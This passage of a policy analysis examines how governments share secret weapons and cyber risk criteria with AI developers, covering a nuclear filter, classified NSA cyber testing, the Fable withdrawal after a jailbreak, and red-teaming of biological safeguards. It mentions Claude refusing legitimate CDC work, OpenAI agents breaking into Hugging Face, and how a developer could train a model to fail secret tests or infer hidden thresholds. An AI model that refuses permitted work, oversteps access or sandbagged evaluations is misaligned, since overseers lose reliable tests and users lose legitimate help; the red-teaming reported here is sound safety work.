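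Another provision could end the work with Anthropic. It directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that the military depends on, prevent its use, or change it substantially without the government's approval. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but Breaking Defense read it as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic.

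An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if the relationship is necessary for national security, and must report it to two of the President's senior advisers within 30 days. The memorandum gives "test and evaluation arrangements" as one possible ground, which nuclear red-teaming of Claude would seem to fit. The provision applies to contracts, so the NNSA might not need a waiver if it works with Anthropic under an unpaid agreement, but neither side has published the terms.

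The policy against companies that can block their own products also complicates weapons safeguards in general. A filter that stops the public from asking about bomb components would also stop a weapons designer at Los Alamos. In a similar case in 2025, the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners found a workaround. The government later cited the episode in court. A developer that adopts the nuclear filter should therefore offer, from the start, a separate version without blocking for cleared users. Otherwise, officials could come to see its safeguards as evidence that it is an unreliable supplier.

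### Depending on one company and one agency

Involving a second agency would reduce the dependence on the NNSA, but it would not have helped in February, because the President's order applied to all agencies. A second company would have been more useful. If Google or OpenAI had also held the list, the NNSA could have kept improving it with them and sent Anthropic the new version when the dispute eased. Meanwhile, people using those companies' chatbots would have had a maintained filter.

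Safety testing also needs to be legally separate from purchasing. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude on its own terms and Anthropic refused. That is an ordinary reason to change suppliers, but the government should still check whether the public version of Claude helps people build nuclear weapons, since the public will go on using it either way. A short agreement could cover only the testing and require it to continue during a commercial dispute. The waiver in NSPM-11 partly does this, but somebody has to ask for it and it lapses within a year, so an automatic exemption would be safer.

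The voluntary terms leave the government exposed as well. As far as the public knows, nothing requires Anthropic to keep the filter running, and the company could raise the score at which it flags a conversation without telling the NNSA. The two sides could agree on a notice period for such changes. They should also settle in advance whether the company may keep the list if the partnership ends, and when a list without updates becomes too old to rely on. A company with a year-old list would still have a useful filter, but its staff may be unable to tell which parts are out of date.

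A direct order from the President would probably have overridden even a good agreement. Congress could give the NNSA a standing duty to offer these tests to any American developer, whatever its other dealings with the government. That would be harder to reverse than a memorandum, which lasts only until a president replaces it (NSM-25 lasted about 19 months).

### Bringing AI companies closer to the weapons laboratories

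If more companies join, more will have links with the institutions that look after America's nuclear weapons. The government is encouraging such links for other reasons. Congress has given the Energy Department $150 million to work with industry on AI models for science, and Anthropic has announced a partnership that could affect all 17 national laboratories. The laboratories have decades of scientific data that companies want for training, and supercomputers that can simulate nuclear reactions and the effects of weapons.

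CSIS warns that these links give spies more places to break in. Classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but the computers that companies and laboratories use to share data and train models are often less protected. An intruder who wanted only a company's model weights might come across information related to nuclear weapons work. The United States might then mistake commercial theft for preparations to attack its nuclear systems and respond far more harshly. Spies may also target the least secure partner instead of the laboratory. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets.

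There is still a good case for the links. AI can help the laboratories find faults in ageing weapons, detect intruders on their networks and track the spread of nuclear technology. CSIS also suggests that the risk of a harsh response may deter some attackers. It recommends strict approval and identity checks for anyone who uses shared laboratory data, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. The links would also benefit a safety programme, because weapons experts who use a company's model every day are likely to notice sooner when it becomes dangerous.

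The nuclear filter needs a much narrower link than these research partnerships do. The two sides can exchange a list, some invented prompts, labels and scores without connecting their networks or giving the company any laboratory data. A classified test brings a copy of the model into the facility, but that copy can stay there.

Each new company still adds a copy of the list that someone could steal. If five companies held it, and each had a 2% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be nearly 10%. That risk seems acceptable for extending the filter to most of the chatbots people use, if the list is too vague to help a weapons programme much. It would be far too high for a list with classified details, so other developers should get the same shareable version as Anthropic.

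## Keeping the threshold secret: the US cyber tests of 2026

For AI models that are good at hacking, the US government keeps the test and the threshold secret and tells the developer only the result, so neither can be stolen from the developer. This reveals less than the nuclear list does, but it also gives the developer much less information to work with.

### What the order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary framework.

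The test is "a classified benchmarking process" that uses standard sets of tasks to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could give a company a full report, a one-word result or nothing.

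Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose which "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model early. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, not to the public, so officials may see it well over a month before ordinary users do.

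Being covered does not mean that a model has failed a test. Section 3 authorises no mandatory licence or permit for new models, so on paper a developer could still release a model after learning that it is covered. The order also applies only to cyber capabilities, not to nuclear or biological weapons.

### What a developer can do with a verdict

With the NNSA's list, Anthropic's engineers could build a filter, see which conversations it flagged and correct its mistakes. A developer told only that its model is "covered" knows that the NSA considers the model good at hacking, but not which skill worried the agency. It can delay the release, restrict the model to vetted users or tighten all its cyber safeguards at once. But if the model crossed the threshold because it is unusually good at attacking the control systems of power stations, the developer might spend a month on a filter against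 fraudulent emails instead.

Keeping the threshold secret matters less for hacking than it would for nuclear weapons, because AI companies already know a lot about hacking. They employ security experts who can legally test a model on practice networks and check whether an attack worked. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. OpenAI did not need government secrets to do this, but no company could assess its model's knowledge of nuclear bomb design in the same way.

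A verdict also reveals less than a list, but developers can compare verdicts with their own test scores. Suppose five of a company's models score 40, 52, 61, 70 and 83 on its own hacking test, and the NSA counts only the top two as covered. If the company's test and the NSA's measure roughly the same thing, the secret threshold is between 61 and 70 on the company's scale. Companies could narrow the range further by sharing their results with each other.

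A company could also submit dozens of half-trained versions of one model to see where the verdict changed. The government seems to have prevented this, though perhaps for reasons other than secrecy. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early versions.

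### What has happened since August

The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the finished version with companies on 4 August but had still not published it by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

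The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Nolan reports that those at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but this does not show that they handed over any models. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to leading developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that Kosiba named no companies and that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational.

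Little is known about the threshold. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". This definition is vaguer and broader than the order's, which mentions only cyber capabilities. The NSA may use a precise number, or its director may rely on judgement.

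If officials take "state of the art" literally, the threshold will rise as models improve. A model that matched the best of August 2026 would be unremarkable by the end of 2027 and might no longer be covered, even though it could break into the same networks. A fixed level of hacking ability would be a better measure of danger, but nearly every new model would soon exceed it, and the NSA would have far more models to test.

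The framework also excludes models with downloadable weights, even though developers cannot recall them after release. The exclusion is partly practical, since the most capable of these models come from Chinese companies that would not volunteer. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But the framework also leaves out American developers of such models, and Nolan found that they were unsure whether they could submit one.

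During the 30 days, the government is to store the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit employees' use of it. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own employees. If so, the rule would briefly cover a company's own use of a model nobody else has, a danger that tests before release usually miss. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, earlier in 2026. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants companies to disclose any system at or above their state-of-the-art level, whatever its stage of development. That would give officials earlier warning, but companies would again receive the many verdicts from which they could work out the threshold.

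The programme may be less voluntary than the order implies. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) of Axios reported on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei did not name the models or the legal power officials used. Some of these cases may predate the framework, since the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

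### The case for secrecy, and against it

If the test became public, adversaries could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026) gives this reason for secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, despite opposing the arrangement overall. Some tasks may also involve unpatched software flaws, and publishing those would help attackers directly.

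Secrecy also makes the test harder to cheat. A developer that had the tasks could train its model to fail them and so avoid the review, while leaving its other hacking skills intact. A developer that knew only the threshold would find this much harder. The case for secrecy is therefore strong for the tasks and weaker for the threshold.

Neither argument justifies hiding the framework, which contains the rules on confidentiality, access and trusted partners. The order does not classify it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but that is not a security reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Companies outside the process cannot prepare for rules they have not seen, and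 their customers may come to prefer government-approved models.

Hickok mainly objects that nobody outside the process can check it. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Even a developer might not learn its own model's result if its staff lack clearances. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

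The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A badly designed test might miss a new kind of attack, or give a high score to a model that has merely memorised published solutions, and nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to notice. A developer that receives only a verdict has no evidence of such errors to report.

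The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money because their agreements restrict outside work. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and no public rule governs who gets it.

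The outside assessors would be a good check on technical mistakes without exposing the test. They would be a weaker check on the government's motives, because they depend on the same agencies for their work. That limitation matters here because the NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the agency has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency with that job might be slow to object to a model that hacks well, or might want to keep it from everyone else.

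The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would attract attackers. Keeping the test within the government prevents it from leaking from a company, but it also means the government holds more company secrets that could be stolen.

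### The withdrawal of Fable in June

The government acted against a model before there was any agreed threshold. On 9 June 2026, a week after the President signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against helping hackers, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 itself only to selected companies. A source quoted by Axios said that Anthropic had first completed tests with the government and received approval to release Fable.

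At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials told the company to withdraw the models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", according to the Axios report cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. the company received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone.

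The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon's experts had found one, and that administration officials believed it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

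The two sides also disagree about the phone calls. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and of not taking the request seriously, while a source close to the company said officials had given no details and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic, told only that there was a threat, asked what it was, and an official in a hurry took the question for a refusal.

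The Commerce Department's power to do this is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter used a rule that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a licence to export something. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, so it is a stretch to say Anthropic has exported the model to them. The department also cited a provision about military intelligence users from particular countries, yet it barred all foreigners.

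The department lifted the controls on 30 June after working with Anthropic for about two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Meanwhile, the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

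Sources told FOX Business that the government had described Fable as the first test case for the new order. The agencies still had seven weeks to set the threshold, so Anthropic could not have known which side of it Fable was on. But a threshold like the order's would not have settled the dispute, because it is based on how well a model can hack, and nobody denied that Mythos 5 was very good at hacking. The dispute was about how easily someone could get round Fable's safeguards and how much harm would follow.

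Settling that in advance would require a second threshold. For instance, the two sides could agree that Anthropic must withdraw a model if a jailbreak lets users find serious new vulnerabilities, but has a week to repair a jailbreak that reveals only known flaws. They could agree on this without disclosing any task from the secret test. Officials would also need a quick way to describe a jailbreak to Anthropic, since the company could not repair a weakness they refused to identify.

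### When the company holds the secret first

In the nuclear work, officials had the dangerous knowledge first and decided how much to give the company, but in December 2026 AI companies had it before officials did. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

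The two companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use.

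VandeHei reports that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that Google had made similar but less extensive disclosures. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. The NSA has since pushed back on such reports (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

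Officials have less legal control over a discovery like this than over a nuclear secret, because the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons does not cover mathematics. If a company finds a weakness in encryption using its own computers, the NSA's wish to keep it secret does not make it classified. Officials may therefore have to ask the company for restraint rather than order it.

The company also has to do work that officials would normally do. It decides which employees need to know and guards the findings against foreign spies. The government has to get enough detail from the company to check the claim.

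The company that made the discovery can calibrate a filter more easily because it knows exactly what to block. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But a precise filter could reveal the secret, as with nuclear weapons. If Claude discussed every branch of number theory except one, a mathematician would know where to look. A broader filter would hinder the cryptographers who design and test new systems.

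Other developers' models may soon be able to find the same weaknesses, but the developers do not know what to watch for, which was Anthropic's problem with nuclear weapons. The government has heard from several companies, so it is well placed to write a broad list of indicators and give it to the other developers, much as the NNSA did for Anthropic. It would need the cooperation of those who found the weaknesses.

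Unlike a bomb design, a weakness in cryptography can be made harmless if people stop using the affected method. The government therefore needs thousands of organisations to change methods without learning what the weaknesses are. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and is not affected by the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The warning helps attackers a little, because it reveals that weaknesses exist and roughly which methods to rule out. It still seems justified, because keeping quiet would have left everyone on the old methods for longer.

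The NSA had a possible conflict of interest here too, since it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, and it could have kept the weaknesses for its own use. Its public warning suggests it put defence first this time, but a company that brings it a similar discovery cannot be sure it always will.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue against slowing the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good answer to the fear that China will find the weaknesses itself, but not to the fear that it will steal them, since China cannot steal an attack that a company has not developed. But a developer that stopped testing its models' cryptographic abilities could release one that finds such weaknesses for anyone who asks. It would make sense to keep testing each new model's abilities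 and pause only the costly further step of turning a weakness into a working attack.

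## What governments share with AI developers about biological weapons

There is no public evidence that any government has given an AI company a list of biological risk indicators like the one the NNSA wrote for nuclear weapons. American and British officials test AI models for biological risks and help companies fix their safeguards. But as far as outsiders can tell, the companies decide for themselves which biological questions those safeguards should block.

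An AI company learns something different from each of these kinds of help. They are easy to confuse because they all involve government experts working with AI companies on the same dangerous subject.

| Kind of help | What the company learns | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | How much the model could help someone build a weapon | The NNSA has tested Claude | CAISI has tested several companies' models |
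| Feedback on safeguards | How people could get round them | The NNSA checked the filter's results | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have found many weaknesses |
| Criteria for the line | Which topics and details should count as dangerous | The NNSA wrote a list of indicators | Nothing publicly known |

A company's rules might cover nine dangerous topics in biology and miss a tenth. Officials who test its filter will look for disguised ways of asking about the nine. Even if the company repairs every weakness they find, questions about the tenth will still get through until someone who knows that topic is dangerous tells the company.

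### What NSM-25 ordered for biology

The Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, was much more tentative about biology than about nuclear weapons. Most of its firm orders on biological testing concerned unclassified work, which it assigned to the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The institute had until 22 April 2025 to try to test at least two leading models before their release, including for whether they could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. It would share the results with the developers. It also had to issue guidance on measuring such abilities.

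For classified tests, section 3.3(g) contained three orders:

- The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had until 22 May 2025 to write a roadmap for future tests of chemical and biological risks.
- The Energy Department had until 21 July 2025 to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run such tests.
- Homeland Security was to provide information about threats, help judge which tests were feasible and interpret the results.

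The roadmap needed safeguards so that others would not mistake the tests for "offensive capability development", a problem that nuclear testers do not have. The United States openly designs nuclear weapons, but an international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, bans developing biological ones. If a secret government laboratory measured how well an AI model could help make a biological weapon, other countries might suspect a weapons programme. The ban also means that no American agency has staff like the NNSA's, who know from their daily work which details a weapon designer needs. Government scientists who work on defences against biological attack probably come closest.

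Section 3.3(g) did not direct officials to help companies decide what a filter should flag. Homeland Security was to advise other agencies, not developers, on reducing the risks. But NSM-25 did not order a list of nuclear indicators either, and the NNSA and Anthropic still produced one. The lack of an order is therefore weak evidence that nobody wrote a biological list.

Other parts of the memorandum dealt more with scientific research than with chatbots. They called for better screening of DNA orders, voluntary standards for publishing biological AI models and data, and guidance, due in April 2026, on biological research done on computers.

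### Whether anyone carried out the orders

No public record shows that the agencies finished the roadmap or that the Energy Department launched the pilot project. The White House rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, just over a year after the roadmap was due and more than ten months after the deadline for the pilot.

The agencies were supposed to give the roadmap to the President's national security adviser, so they may have written it without telling the public. A pilot project would be harder to hide because it needs staff, money and a secure building, but a weapons laboratory already has all of these.

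The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), published the day after the memorandum, describes the department as leading the nuclear tests but only coordinating assessments of chemical and biological threats. Its undated web page *What is Super Intelligence? (SI)* says the department is developing adversarial tests of AI models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some biological work seems to exist, but the department does not say whether it is classified or grew out of the pilot.

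Homeland Security's advice would leave even less trace, because officials would have given it to other officials. But the department had already described the companies' problem in a public report finished in April 2024. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office found that companies had "inconsistent access" to expertise on chemical and biological threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said the companies all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how".

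The office recommended that the government write test questions for AI models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". These thresholds would have been the closest equivalent in biology to the NNSA's list. The office also suggested training testers about particular high-risk materials if they passed background checks or obtained clearances. FedScoop found it unclear what the recommendation would involve, and there is no public sign that the government carried it out.

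In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, an official said the office had published its report on chemical and biological threats, while the Energy Department was writing a separate, classified one on nuclear and radiological threats. The official added that AI models already contained some chemical and biological formulas. A government can still hold secrets about who might use such knowledge and how, but it has less chance of keeping the basic science from an AI company.

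Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum that replaced NSM-25 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The new memorandum's published text orders no biological tests, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had already given that task to CAISI, which is to lead evaluations of national security risks with developers and agencies that have expertise in biological threats. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that NSM-25 had a similar provision. The duty to test for biological risks therefore survived in some form, but the orders for a classified roadmap and pilot lapsed.

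### Testing under the CAISI agreements

CAISI brings in experts from other parts of the government through a group called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group on 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after NSM-25. (NIST is CAISI's parent body.) The first members came from:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA;
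- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency.

By May 2026 the group included people from more than ten agencies. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. Members develop test methods, assess risks together and red-team models. The group includes both medical researchers and security officials, the right mix of people to write a list of biological indicators, but NIST does not list that among the group's tasks.

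On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI can test models before and after release, and that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

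NIST does not say how many of the evaluations covered biological risks, or whether any took place in a classified setting. An evaluation could also mean anything from a day of automated questions to months of red-teaming. OpenAI has confirmed that some of the work was biological, writing in September 2025 that CAISI had been evaluating its models' chemical and biological abilities, among others, for more than a year.

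Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". The official announcement says only that the agreements "support" such testing. CAISI therefore has permission to ask the companies' models questions based on secret information about biological threats, but has not said that it has done so.

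NIST also says that evaluators from across the government regularly provide feedback through TRAINS, but it does not specify whether the companies receive it. If they do, a government biologist could use the feedback to warn a company that its filter misses an important topic. That warning would give the company knowledge that helps it decide what to block, even if nobody called it a list. This seems the most likely way for such knowledge to reach companies without any announcement.

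### British tests of biological safeguards

The British government has published less about classified testing but has worked more visibly on biological safeguards. It founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study risks including AI help with chemical and biological weapons, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

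In May 2025 the institute began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, along with models that had some refusals removed. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations, and it switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

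The two teams met about once a week. The testers looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The testers mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to software changes and others to more training for the filters. Towards the end, an attacker would have needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal jailbreak and would have set off many warnings while doing so. OpenAI concluded that it would probably have noticed and banned anyone who tried this on the public version.

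Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work by both institutes on Anthropic's filters, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Officials could see the filters' scores while attacking them, which helped the officials find weaknesses faster. The teams were in touch every day at critical times. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

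This is good evidence that government feedback improves safeguards, although most of it comes from companies describing their own progress. But the tests started from the companies' rules. OpenAI defined biological misuse in its own policies and gave the British testers its internal guidance on the subject. Anthropic gave officials detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. With the nuclear filter, by contrast, officials had told Anthropic which conversations to worry about.

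The testers may still have noticed gaps in the rules. OpenAI says the British team combined red-teaming skills with expertise in biosecurity. Because the institute is part of the government, it can presumably consult defence and intelligence specialists whom a company could not. Anthropic values governments' knowledge of intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). It also says the two institutes identified places where its threat models might need more evidence.

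An official who asks why a company has assumed that attackers would struggle with a particular step hints that the assumption is wrong. Asking this comes close to sharing knowledge about the line, but the company still has to find the answer itself, and it may look in the wrong place.

The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls these collaborations voluntary, so a company can choose not to take part. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time, but that had also been true of Mythos 5, which the institute did test. The institute later tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. For Mythos 5.1, however, any Anthropic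 staff who relied on British experts to find gaps in the company's biological safeguards would have had to do without them.

### What secrecy could be hiding

Governments may have shared more than they have announced. The NNSA tested Claude for about seven months before the public heard of it, and the public learned of the agency's list of indicators only when Anthropic announced the finished filter. If officials gave a company a biological list in the summer of 2026, that could easily still be secret. The list might be controlled but unclassified, and shared on the condition that the company not mention it. Officials could also have briefed a few employees with clearances, who could then have changed the company's rules without telling colleagues why.

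There is reason to doubt that a detailed list exists. Anthropic publicised the nuclear filter, but neither it nor OpenAI mentioned any official criteria when describing at length their work with government biosecurity testers. In February 2026, Anthropic was still complaining that restricted information limited its understanding of the most advanced threats, which would be unlikely if it had a thorough government list. However, the list could cover only simpler weapons or have arrived later.

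Government experts have probably given some companies informal advice, since they often talk with company staff. Anthropic probably had not received a list as developed as the nuclear one by February, and much less is known about the other companies.

### Company thresholds and hired experts

Without official criteria, companies set their own. This is easier in biology than in nuclear weapons work because no "born secret" rule covers what a company's biologists write.

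Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain. OpenAI has a similar category called High Capability. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as the first model the company treated as High Capability in biology.

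These thresholds help a company decide how strong its safeguards should be, but they do not specify which questions a filter should block. A model that crosses the CB-1 threshold may need a strict filter, and someone still has to decide whether a student's question about growing bacteria should trigger it.

Companies employ biologists to make such decisions. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* reports that people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and check the data the company uses to evaluate its safeguards. OpenAI has also worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory to study how AI could help with laboratory work, and has spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards. These experts can tell whether an answer is scientifically correct, but they are less likely to know what proved difficult in past weapons programmes or what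 intelligence agencies have learned about people seeking such weapons now.

Outsiders can examine some of this reasoning. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* looks at how Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1, and notes that the newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. The test was only about three months old when Anthropic released the model, but Anthropic had released several stronger models in the meantime.

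### Turning a threat into test questions

Private researchers have also tried to work out systematically what an attacker would need to know. The most detailed public account comes from a series of papers on the Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework, a method for writing questions that show whether an AI model could help with a biological attack. The first paper, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues' *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (2025), deals only with bacteria. It describes how the researchers moved from a general threat to specific questions:

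1. Ten experts corrected a draft outline of how an attack might unfold, from the decision to seek a biological weapon to the effort to avoid being caught. The final outline had nine categories, divided into 27 elements.
2. The same experts listed what an attacker would have to do at each stage, which produced 117 tasks. They marked each one as essential or merely helpful and estimated how much AI could contribute.
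3. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask.
4. The researchers removed duplicates, questions about terrorism in general and questions that were easy to answer without AI. That left 1,361.

They later turned these into a final set of 1,010 test questions that people could not easily answer with an ordinary web search.

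The eight non-experts were there because unskilled attackers are more likely than skilled ones to attempt a biological attack, and have more to gain from a chatbot's help. Unskilled attackers' questions may also be the hardest for a filter to judge. Ackerman and colleagues point out that an unskilled attacker and a harmless beginner might type the same question.

Some government knowledge probably influenced the outline. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House science office. They could not repeat secrets, but years of reading classified reports might affect which tasks a person considers essential. A company that uses the questions benefits from that judgement without learning any classified information behind it.

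The researchers, a private team, also had to decide for themselves what to keep secret and who could see it. Each task may be harmless alone, as with the compilations that the Energy Department worries about, but the ordered list could serve as a blueprint for an attack. The team therefore shares the list only with people it has vetted, and it withheld details of four categories from the published outline.

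The project's members say none of them had ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. The NNSA's experts have an advantage over them because their colleagues build nuclear weapons.

In the third paper in the series, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested the method by putting the 1,010 questions to one downloadable model, which they did not name to avoid drawing attention to it. The model refused about 8% of the questions, but this is a poor guide to how often it refuses in ordinary use, because the researchers worked around its refusals to get more answers to grade. Fifteen experts scored 942 answers. On average, they gave the answers 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness, and rated the danger to the public at 3.4.

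About 10% of the answers scored at least 6 for accuracy, completeness and danger, and 1% scored at least 8 on all three. Ackerman and colleagues gave the model an overall grade of B+ under the stricter standard and A- under the more relaxed one. These grades need some caution because the figures for one of the three measures behind them are inconsistent. That measure counts answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete, which they put at 48% of all answers but between 76% and 94% in each of the nine categories.

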